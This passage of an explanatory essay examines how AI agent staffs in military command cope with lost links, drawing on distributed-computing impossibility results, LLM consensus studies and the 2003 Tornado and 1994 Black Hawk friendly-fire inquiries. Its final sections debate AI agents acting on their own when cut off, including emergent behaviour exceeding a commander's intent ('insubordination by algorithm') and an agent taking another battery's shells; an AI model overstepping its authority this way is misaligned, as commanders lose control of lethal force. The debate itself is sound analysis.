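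No fixed number of messages is enough for the two generals to agree to attack if any message can be lost. Zero messages are too few, because B never hears of the attack. Suppose that k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

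Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge, a stricter form of the mutual belief that Tambe's pilots needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that generals who always attack together must have common knowledge of the attack when they make it. Each message adds only one level of "A knows that B knows". When messages may fail to arrive, exchanging them can't make a fact common knowledge if it wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. Any protocol that rules out a lone attack therefore rules out every attack. This holds even if the second division may attack at any time after the first.

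The same applies to a fires agent and an agent that moves troops, if a barrage and an assault are each useless without the other. They can avoid this problem by agreeing on a plan before the link fails. If both have orders for 04:00 and their clocks match, they need no message to start together. But they could not guarantee that they would call off the attack together, because the proof also applies to cancelling.

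A link with a guaranteed maximum delay also allows common knowledge if the agents' clocks match. If every message arrives within five minutes, an order stamped 03:00 is common knowledge by 03:05. Without matching clocks, uncertainty about the delay is enough to prevent this. Halpern and Moses describe a message with no time stamp that arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. Each further level of knowledge then takes another full delay, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

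Agents that can accept a small risk have an easier task. Suppose A will attack regardless and sends the plan by three routes, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the routes fail independently, B misses all three copies one time in a thousand (0.1³ = 0.001). A jammer that covered all three routes would make this much more likely.

### One target list, two headquarters

Agents that never need to act at the same instant may still need to share a record. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) defined these terms precisely and proved the conjecture, now known as the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means the service behaves as if it kept one copy of the record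 and handled requests one at a time. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means both properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

Suppose a northern and a southern headquarters share a target list, and the link between them fails. At 02:10 the north removes a bridge from the list because refugees are crossing it. At 02:15 a fires agent in the south asks whether the bridge is still a target. Nothing has crossed the link, so the southern computers have the same information as if the north had changed nothing. If they answer, they must answer as they would in that case, that the bridge is a target. They can avoid this wrong answer only by not answering. This is essentially Gilbert and Lynch's proof, with a target list in place of their stored value.

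| During the partition | The south refuses | The south uses its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| The north has removed the bridge | The south can't strike the bridge | The south may strike the refugees |
| A missile launcher appears in the south | The launcher may escape | The south can list it and strike it |
| Both headquarters want to strike one depot | Only the north strikes | Both may strike |

Refusal need not stop both headquarters, because if the north holds the master copy, it can carry on while the south waits. A designer can also choose differently for different requests, for example by letting the south add its own targets but not strike any that the north listed. Legal limits may determine the choice for some strikes.

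Gilbert and Lynch also proved that timers don't remove the choice, but timers can limit wrong answers to cases where a message is lost. Without a clock, an agent can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so a system that always responds may give wrong answers even when no message is lost. Suppose the agents have timers, a message takes at most 20 seconds to arrive, and processing it in the north takes at most 5. The southern agent can wait 45 seconds for a reply (20 + 5 + 20) before it uses its own copy. It will then use old data only when a message has been lost, and it can warn the officer that the answer may be out of date.

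Agreement can fail even on a network that loses no messages. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that if processes must all agree on yes or no, messages can take any length of time and even one process may crash, then every protocol that follows fixed rules has some run in which it never decides. This holds even when every message eventually arrives, according to the University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*. The proof shows that, from a position where both outcomes are still possible, some pattern of delays can always keep them possible, because processes can't tell a slow process from a crashed one. Practical systems avoid this by changing the assumptions. Some use timeouts, which let them decide once messages start arriving promptly. Others let processes choose at random when they are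 stuck, so that the chance of never deciding falls to zero. Neither method helps a small group that has lost contact with the rest. If seven agents split into groups of four and three, a majority rule lets the four keep deciding, but the three have to wait.

### Conclusions that later reports cannot overturn

Much of a staff's work avoids these limits. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Under this theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means waiting for other machines to confirm something, beyond receiving their data. A program P is monotonic if more input can only add to its output, so if T contains all the reports in S, then P(T) contains P(S).

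The simple half of the proof is that if new reports never cancel old conclusions, the order in which they arrive doesn't matter, and all machines reach the same result once they have the same reports. The other half concerns programs that aren't monotonic. Even with all the data on one machine, such a program must still check whether the other machines hold more, because one further report could overturn its answer. That check is a form of coordination, and a broken link prevents it. Hellerstein and Alvaro conclude that the programs that need no coordination are exactly those that can stay both consistent and available during a partition.

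The theorem gives a designer a test for each staff task.

| Task | Could a later report overturn the result? | Can a cut-off agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool sightings of enemy vehicles | No | Yes |
| Report that at least ten different tanks have crossed | No | Yes |
| Detect that two agents are each waiting for the other | No | Yes |
| Declare a valley empty | Yes, a single sighting would | No |
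| Assign the last missile | Yes, if another agent has assigned it | No |
| Confirm that nobody has withdrawn a target | Yes | No |

Sightings pass only if each one includes a time, as in "tanks at the bridge at 03:40", because "tanks at the bridge" becomes false when the tanks leave. The theorem guarantees only that the agents' pictures will match once they have exchanged all their reports. During a partition each picture may be badly incomplete, so an agent can rely on the tanks it has seen but can't conclude anything from a lack of sightings.

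A designer can sometimes rewrite a task so that more of it can be done without coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro's example is Amazon's shopping cart, which several servers update without consulting each other. Deleting an item would normally require coordination, so the servers keep one list of additions and another of deletions, and both lists only grow. Checkout still needs coordination, because a deletion might be on its way. A target list could work in the same way, with headquarters adding and withdrawing targets while cut off. The strike, like checkout, would still need coordination, because an agent that hadn't received a withdrawal could hit a target that headquarters had withdrawn.

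Shops often skip the coordination and apologise, perhaps with a coupon, if an item is out of stock. A logistics agent that has promised the same truck twice could likewise send another later. A fires agent cannot make up for a strike on a withdrawn target in this way.

The "only if" half of the theorem holds for asynchronous networks, but *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) gives a setting with synchronised rounds in which it fails. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, have since proved the theorem in a simpler model. For tasks that fail the test, the older results show that coordination is needed somewhere, but not where it is needed or what it must achieve. *Complete CALM* (2026) aims to identify both.

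### Twelve interceptors and two cells

Even a scarce weapon can pass the test if the staff divides it up in advance, as the two logistics agents could have done with their 12 trucks. Database designers call this method escrow. Suppose two air-defence cells share 12 interceptors, and either cell can fire any of them. Before the link fails, the staff gives each cell the right to use six. Each cell then needs only its own count to make sure it never promises more than six, so together they can never promise more than 12, whichever messages are lost.

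The drawback appears when the threats are unevenly divided between the cells. If nine missiles approach the northern cell and three approach the southern one, the north can engage only six. It must refuse the other three while three of the south's interceptors go unused. The table shows how many threats the cells can engage, with one interceptor per threat.

| Threats (north, south) | Shared stock, link working | Split 6 and 6 | Split 8 and 4 |
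|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 9, 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 3, 9 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

An uneven split works better than an even one when the forecast is right and worse when it is wrong. The cells can adjust their shares while the link works, as long as the cell giving up interceptors reduces its own count before it tells the other cell. If that message is lost, neither cell can use those interceptors until the link returns, but the two cells never count the same interceptor. A single remaining interceptor can't be split, so the staff has to assign it to one cell before the link fails.

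### How hard it is to plan for separation

A staff could try to work out before a break what each agent should do in every situation that might follow. Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard this is in a standard planning model, where each action changes the situation with known probabilities and the agents share one goal over a fixed number of steps. When two or more agents each see only part of the situation, finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A method that fast does exist for a single planner who sees everything. For a single planner with partial information, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is an intermediate level of difficulty.

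The number of possible plans grows quickly even in a tiny case. Suppose an agent takes five actions, has two options each time, and receives one of two possible reports between actions. Its plan must cover every sequence of reports it might have received by each step, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 cases. With two options in each case, there are 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of plans.

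A single planner also faces many possible histories, but it can summarise what it has seen in one estimate of the situation and plan from that. Separated agents have no common estimate, because the best action for each depends on what the other has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common estimate, and notes that a channel that made every observation public would make the problem centralised again.

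This result concerns the worst case and the best possible plan, and a staff can often manage with a good plan for an easier problem. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem, including some goal-directed ones that an algorithm can solve quickly. It concentrates on agents whose actions don't affect each other's situation and whose observations are independent. Two fires agents in separate valleys might come close to meeting these conditions, but a fires agent and the logistics agent that supplies it would not. In the classes studied, letting the agents communicate could improve results but did not change the worst-case difficulty.

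### Filling in what the others are doing

A cut-off agent that can't compute the best plan might still make a reasonable assumption about the agent it can't see. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) tested this idea mathematically. In their model, agents take turns choosing actions that improve their own scores. One agent can no longer see a second agent's action, so it has to replace the scores that depend on that action with a substitute, such as the best, worst or average score it might be getting.

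In an example with three agents and two options each, the good outcome has a total value of 3 − δ and the bad one 5δ, where δ is a small number. With δ = 0.01, the totals are 2.99 and 0.05. With full information, the agents settle on the good outcome. Once the first agent can no longer observe the second, every reasonable substitute for the missing information makes it switch, and the others follow it to the bad outcome.

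In that example, the first agent depends heavily on the second, so Brown and colleagues asked whether weaker dependence would help. They considered games in which any agent that raises its own score by changing its action raises the group's score by the same amount. For any ε above zero, however small, they built such a game in which the hidden agent can change the first agent's score by at most ε. Yet the best outcome the agents reach after the failure is worth no more than ε times the worst they could have reached before it. A tiny gap in one agent's information can be enough to make it choose the wrong action, and the others then adjust to its mistakes.

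These are constructed cases, and Brown and colleagues did not estimate how often they would arise. The agents also had no memory, so they could not learn from what the hidden agent had done before. For small games, there is a useful lower bound on the group's score. If agents mostly choose their best action but occasionally experiment, and a game has fewer than k combinations of actions, the group keeps at least 1 − 8ε(k − 1) of its best score. With ε = 0.001, three agents with two options each have eight combinations, so k = 9 and they keep at least 93.6%. Five agents with three options each have 243 combinations, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

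Brown and colleagues also found that hiding the second agent from everyone can do less harm than hiding it from only one agent. If all the agents share the same goal and the others assume that the hidden agent is acting for the best, the group keeps at least 1 − ε of its best score. Brown and colleagues warn against treating this as design advice without more research. The result suggests that one agent having different information from its teammates can be a bigger problem than all of them missing the same information.

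### Could more capable agents work out what the others will do?

A capable model might do much better than a fixed substitute. Two copies of it with the same orders, doctrine and last report could often predict each other's next move, which can make joint action worthwhile. Suppose a joint attack gains 10 points and a lone attack loses 50. If p is the probability an agent gives to the other joining, it should attack when 10p > 50(1 − p), or when p is above 83%. Good inference could raise p from 70% to 90% and so change the decision. If a lone attack lost 990 points, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure.

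Reasoning can't give the two generals the certainty they lack. Halpern and Moses's proof already covers agents that draw every conclusion that follows from what they have seen, however much computing that would take. Even these agents can't work out whether the last message reached the other side, because their data would look the same either way. Identical copies of an agent also diverge once they receive different reports, and after the link breaks, each copy sees only its own part of the battle.

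Tests so far suggest that language-model agents are far from ideal reasoners about each other, even with a perfect network. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50. Every message arrived, and the agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers, with no reason to prefer any of them. Of 600 runs with no hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, and few groups agreed on a wrong value.

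Agreement depended on both the model and the instructions. Agents built on Qwen3-14B agreed in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The larger model's rate was 75.4% when the instructions did not mention possible traitors and 59.1% when they did. A staff that warns its agents about deception may therefore make them less likely to agree when there is none. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also found large differences between models, and most open models reached consensus less often than people do. The open models did best when they sent messages to the whole network, which a partition would prevent.

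*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related problem. Agents keep changing their answers, so a majority in one round may be gone by the next. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested groups with some hostile members. Agents sometimes failed to agree even when the hostile share was small enough for a known algorithm to succeed.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. A fully connected group of seven agents, six of them faulty, scored 90% on maths problems. However, the test used only ten problems, and the faults were in the agents rather than the links. One good agent can also solve a maths problem alone and defend its answer, but it cannot settle the time of a joint attack alone, because 04:00 is right only if the other side has chosen it too.

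A short conventional program would win the version of Berdoz and colleagues' game without traitors in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. A staff could have language models draft the options and such a program choose between them. This would remove the delays the models caused, but the program would still need a working link to collect the options.

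## What has happened when links failed in real command systems?

On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters had shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In both cases, the people who fired lacked information that others on their own side had.

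Patriot's software followed fixed rules, and people made the decisions in northern Iraq. Because neither case involved a language model, the two accidents are better evidence of how command systems handle missing information than of how AI agents would behave. Official investigators examined both closely, so the broken links can be separated from the other causes.

### A Patriot battery on its own

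The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the Tornado, which had just begun its descent, as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The battery challenged the aircraft with an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

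The RAF Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The table sorts them by whether they involved a link.

| Factor | What the Board found | Lost link? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery operating autonomously | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Yes |
| Tornado's IFF | A fault, probably in the power supply, stopped it replying | Yes |
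| Battery's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes | Possibly |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries | Partly |
| Classification criteria | The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad | No |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
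| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | No |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

The battery could still reach its battalion headquarters by radio through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. But without its own equipment, the crew could not see the fullest available picture of the airspace. The Board thought the lack of equipment might also explain why the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes, which it had difficulty receiving. If so, the late shipment of that equipment weakened two safeguards. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer a Mode 1 challenge, which is doubtful if its whole IFF system had lost power.

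The Board was most confident about the transponder, concluding that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The Board made a weaker claim about the communications equipment, that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

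The missing equipment would have given the battery a better picture, but possibly not a good one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that American air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. The communication links were inadequate, and so was the ability to match one radar's tracks with another's. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

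The American and British findings differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. Each side had a reason to stress the other's faults, but the British Board also blamed the RAF's own equipment and instructions, which makes its longer list of causes more credible.

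The Tornado's crew almost certainly did not know that their IFF had failed. Ground staff had tested it before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew had to know about the fault to follow them, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The head of RAF Strike Command later called for every aircraft to exchange a challenge and reply with a controller after take-off. This would test the complete link, while checking the switches confirms only that the equipment is turned on.

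### When silence counts as a sign of an enemy

Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A missing reply is some evidence of an enemy, because a missile never replies and a friendly aircraft usually does. How much weight it should get depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area.

During the 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of sorties, 410 friendly flights would not have replied, or about 46 for each missile. An object that didn't reply would therefore still have been far more likely to be a friend.

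The software also looked at the object's flight path. Suppose that one friendly flight in a hundred resembles a missile, whether or not its IFF works. About four friendly flights would then give no IFF reply and also resemble a missile, compared with nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the objects that met both conditions would be friendly. If tighter criteria matched only one friendly flight in a thousand, that share would fall to about 4%. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the difference between ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but it shows why the Board wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, instead of the programmed criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

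The Defense Science Board made a similar point about scale. With about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each battery had observed each flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken attacks. Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In the second, the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

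A staff of agents could make the same mistake with an empty field in a message. Suppose the fires agent receives a list of places where civilians are sheltering and avoids striking them. If the link fails and the software supplies an empty list, the agent may act as if there are no civilians. The designers would have to give it different inputs for "no civilians reported" and "no report received". Patriot could not make that distinction, because a missile and a Tornado with a dead transponder both sent nothing.

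### Five ways to warn the fighters

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. The operation included an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft, a flying radar station whose crew tracked and directed the other aircraft. On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser to the town of Irbil. Two F-15 fighters entered the zone to check it for hostile aircraft and detected the helicopters on radar. The pilots made one pass each, mistook the helicopters for Russian-made Iraqi Hinds, and shot them down.

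The pilots could have learned in at least five ways that the helicopters were friendly. The details come mainly from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the US General Accounting Office's review for Congress of the Air Force's investigation, and from *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

| Source of warning | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Daily flight orders | They listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times |
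| Direct radio contact | The helicopters and fighters used different frequencies and incompatible radio modes |
| IFF | The fighters received no lasting reply, for reasons still partly unexplained |
| The AWACS crew | They knew about the flight but did not warn the pilots |
| Looking at the helicopters | The pilots passed too fast and too far away to see the markings |

These safeguards were not independent. The Army ran the helicopters and the Air Force ran the fighters, under separate chains of command that met only near the top. The orders lacked flight times because the Army's missions changed from day to day, and its updates came too late to include. The commanders had also abolished a post for coordinating the two services without creating a channel to replace it.

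The radio problem arose partly from a defence against jamming. The F-15s' new radios had an anti-jamming mode, HAVE QUICK II, which the Black Hawks lacked. To talk to a helicopter, a fighter pilot had to switch that mode off. The pilots' orders listed the types of aircraft that required this, but omitted Black Hawks. The helicopter crews also stayed on the frequency used on the way to the zone. The operation's commander testified that his staff had told him this was a safety measure, because the helicopters did not have the new radios. Leveson and colleagues point out that switching to the zone's frequency would not have put the crews in touch with the fighters anyway.

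The identification codes also differed. Aircraft were supposed to use Mode 1 code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The helicopters were still using 42, as Black Hawk pilots routinely did, and nobody had told them this was wrong. The president of the Air Force's investigation board concluded that the wrong code had stopped the F-15s from receiving a Mode 1 reply. GAO found that this conclusion was wrong. On several of the attempts the lead pilot described, his equipment should have shown any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code.

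Leveson and colleagues attribute this finding to Mode 4, but GAO's explanation concerns Modes 1 and 2. The Mode 4 failure remains unexplained. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a friendly reply. Nine days later, he testified that it had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to a system anomaly. The code mismatch was a real fault, but it cannot explain why the fighters received no reply while the AWACS was receiving Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies from the same helicopters.

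The AWACS crew could therefore have supplied the missing information. The AWACS received steady replies from the helicopters for about two minutes before the aircraft came too close together for its screens to separate them. The F-15 pilots twice reported their contacts by radio. The first time, the crew answered that they had nothing there. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar contact but did not mention friendly helicopters. The link between the fighters and the AWACS was working, but the crew did not use it to warn the pilots.

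One reason was how the crew had handled an earlier loss of signal. When the helicopters flew into mountains, their radar and IFF returns faded. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter. The surveillance officer sent the senior director an on-screen arrow to ask about the stray symbol, but he did not answer, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. At his court martial, which acquitted him, the senior director said the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. They had also dropped the symbol because commanders on the ground could see the same picture, and an old position would have made that picture inaccurate.

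His reasoning shows how hard it is to choose between stale data and no data. Leaving the symbol in place would have shown a position that nobody could confirm, but removing it took away the crew's only visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. Labelling the symbol with the time of last contact would have avoided both problems. The crew treated silence as a sign that nobody was flying, whereas the Patriot software had treated it as a sign of an enemy.

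### How each unit drifted from the common procedure

Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* to "practical drift", in which what units do gradually moves away from what the written procedures require. Each unit finds a way of working that suits its own tasks. This does little harm while the units rarely deal with each other, but when they suddenly have to work together, each expects the others to follow rules they no longer use.

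The inquiries give several examples. One AWACS controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to another when they entered the zone, but nobody had set out a procedure for helicopters. The first controller kept the helicopters, probably because they usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed a waste of effort. This worked until the day they flew deep into the zone. The controller then heard that they were going to "Lima", a code name he did not recognise or look up, and he still thought they were near the border. Officials had also exempted the helicopters from the rule that fighters must enter first, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

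Leveson and colleagues accept much of this account but dispute one detail. Snook partly blames the missed handover on a broken computer terminal, which hampered communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, so a working terminal might have made no difference. If they are right, repairing the terminal would not have removed the cause of the missed handover.

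Drift explains the behaviour of the helicopter and AWACS crews better than that of the fighter pilots, although Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict. The pilots had read the order requiring them to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS with authority to stop an attack. About a week earlier, the officer in that role on another flight had told two F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. They ignored him at first, and the director of air operations then repeated to the F-15 representative that the officer's decisions were final. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem, made worse by rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had already shot down enemy aircraft.

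In the earlier episode, a working link prevented an attack, but only after several orders. GAO was unsure whether a call to the same post on 14 April would have changed the result. The officer on duty that day had been listening to the exchange, but he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon and was still working out what to do when they did.

AI agents may not take shortcuts as tired or busy people do, but different teams will maintain and update them. A new version of the intelligence agent might report positions in a format that the fires agent misreads. Leveson and colleagues call this kind of mismatch "asynchronous evolution" and find it in both the radios and the organisation. Testing each agent separately would miss it, and so would checking that the link is up, because the messages would arrive intact.

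### How much time there was to check

The two cases differ in time pressure. If the Patriot crew had faced a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. They also had to decide with little outside help, and the system's largely automatic design encouraged them to trust its answer. The Defense Science Board thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

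The F-15 pilots had much more time. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters and were flying away from the area where the Kurds were sheltering. According to the operation's mission director, the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and his wingman for two or three. When the leader asked him to confirm the identification, the wingman answered "tally two", meaning that he could see two helicopters. The leader took this to mean two Iraqi helicopters.

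A deadline therefore can't explain both accidents. A longer time limit might have saved the Tornado, but the rules in northern Iraq were already meant to slow engagements down, and the pilots acted before anyone used the time. An automated fires agent could behave like either crew: it might have only a minute before a target escapes, or it might have an hour and still send its plan in ten seconds because its instructions don't require it to wait.

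### Units that did well with poor links

Patriot batteries also performed well in the same war, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A weakly connected air defence system can evidently do its main job when each battery has its own radar, missiles and authority to fire. The Board's public summary does not report how good the links were at the batteries that made these interceptions, so the record does not show whether isolated batteries did as well as connected ones.

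In northern Iraq, an F-16 squadron filled a gap in its information before the gap caused harm. Its pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters, so its leader made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight times. The F-15 squadron flew higher and did not ask for them. The operation's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter times in their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. The F-16 squadron's initiative protected its own pilots, but it also kept the commander, who was best placed to fix the problem, from noticing that the F-15 squadron lacked the times.

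The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted afterwards that the operation had run for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk is the same every day, then with 95% confidence, 1,000 days without an accident rule out only a daily risk above 0.3%, or about one accident a year.

Helicopter pilots testified that they had complained in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, about how often fighters were locking their radars onto them. They said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. Leveson and colleagues cite this testimony from a book by the mother of one of the officers killed. The Black Hawks got suitable radios after the shootdown.

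## What should an agent do on its own once it is cut off?

Suppose the intelligence agent expects 40 enemy tanks to start crossing the northern bridge at 04:00, while refugees crowd the southern one. At 03:40 the commander approves a strike on the northern bridge, to begin when the tanks arrive. The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, is to keep the tanks out of the town on the near bank. At 03:45 the fires agent loses its intelligence feed for 20 minutes, but it can still send orders to the guns.

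NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though the Pentagon's agents do not yet strike on their own. The human needs a working link to monitor the agent unless they are beside it.

### Three answers to a 20-minute gap

Some people think the agent should stop and hold. They argue that if a commander approved a strike because of a report, the approval should lapse once nobody can tell whether the report is still true. Advocates of mission command, which gives subordinates freedom to act within their commander's intent, think the agent should continue, because commanders state their intent so that subordinates can act when they can't ask for orders. Others would hand the job to an officer, because they think decisions about force need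 human judgement.

The best answer depends on what happens during the gap, which the agent can't see.

| Between 03:45 and 04:05 | Hold | Continue the approved plan | Hand over to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tanks keep to the northern bridge | Some tanks cross unharmed | The strike hits them | The strike hits them if the officer can confirm the target in time |
| The tanks switch to the southern bridge | The tanks cross unharmed | The shells hit an empty bridge | The officer may hear of the switch by telephone |
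| Refugees move to the northern bridge | The guns do not hit them | The strike hits them | The officer may hear of the move and stop the strike |

By 04:00 the agent's last report is 15 minutes old. If the enemy changes route at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that the report is still right is e^(−15/120) = 0.882. Firing is then worthwhile on average only if the harm from a mistaken strike is less than about 7.5 times the benefit of a correct one (0.882 ÷ 0.118). Wasting shells on an empty bridge might meet that condition, but killing refugees would not, and the law of war limits such a strike regardless of this calculation. For a fuel depot that moves once a month, a 15-minute-old report has a better than 99.9% chance of still being right. The same 20-minute gap could therefore justify holding the strike on the bridge but continuing one on the depot.

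An agent can hold fire and still continue its other work. If two tanks cross each minute, the last of the 40 will cross at about 04:20. An agent that kept the guns aimed and the shells ready could fire at 04:07, two minutes after the feed returned, which gives an officer time to confirm the target. By then 14 tanks would be across. If the agent had stopped all work and needed ten more minutes to prepare, 34 would be across.

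### Why advocates want to command agents

Mission command combines central planning with decentralised execution. The commander explains what the operation must achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how. In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a writer who has served as an enlisted airman and a junior officer and has led cyber missions argues that the Pentagon should treat AI agents as subordinates of this kind rather than as tools. Commanders would learn what their agents can do, give them an intent that fits those abilities, and then watch how they perform when cut off, while remaining responsible for everything the agents did.

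The author's practical evidence is a hobby project, a growing group of agents that he has run in his basement since 2023. There are now several dozen, and they try to find underpriced AI hardware before resellers buy it. He writes that they work around the clock within his intent even when he is unreachable, and that he learned to express that intent through trial and error. He gives no count of successes and failures. An agent that misunderstood an order might buy the wrong graphics card, so the experiment is weak evidence about decisions that could kill people.

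His argument about where the model runs is stronger. Many agents send their data to a language model in a distant data centre. An agent that loses that connection stops working, so it can't choose between holding and continuing. He therefore runs a 27-billion-parameter model on his own machines. A data centre under military control would not help a unit that couldn't reach it. Any plan for a fires agent to act alone depends on a model at the same site, or at least a simple program there that can hold fire.

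### The charge of insubordination

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue instead that autonomous agents should not be the main drivers of military command, and that AI should support people who keep both the judgement and the responsibility. Both work at the National Defense University, though the article gives their own opinions. They warn that emergent behaviour, which nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated, can lead a system to exceed its commander's intent, and call this "insubordination by algorithm". They also argue that a human commander can slow the pace of events, while two opposing automated systems might escalate faster than anyone could follow.

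Their definition is too broad to settle the question. Mission command depends on subordinates doing things their commander did not anticipate. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed and crosses at a ford departs from the plan but still serves its purpose. Unexpected behaviour becomes insubordination only when it violates the commander's intent or exceeds the subordinate's authority, and the dispute is about whether an agent can recognise that boundary.

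Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, ask what should happen when an initiative replaces the original goal, or needs resources from a neighbouring unit. Both questions are useful tests for the fires agent. Moving the strike from 04:00 to 04:03 would stay within the plan. Taking shells from the next battery might serve the commander's intent, but it could leave that battery unable to carry out its own orders, which the agent couldn't see while cut off. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that mission command can't be automated at all, partly because it relies on trust and on a commander's feeling for the unit. Their questions are also consistent with the narrower conclusion that an agent should commit only what the commander has already given it.

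### Can an agent read its commander's intent?

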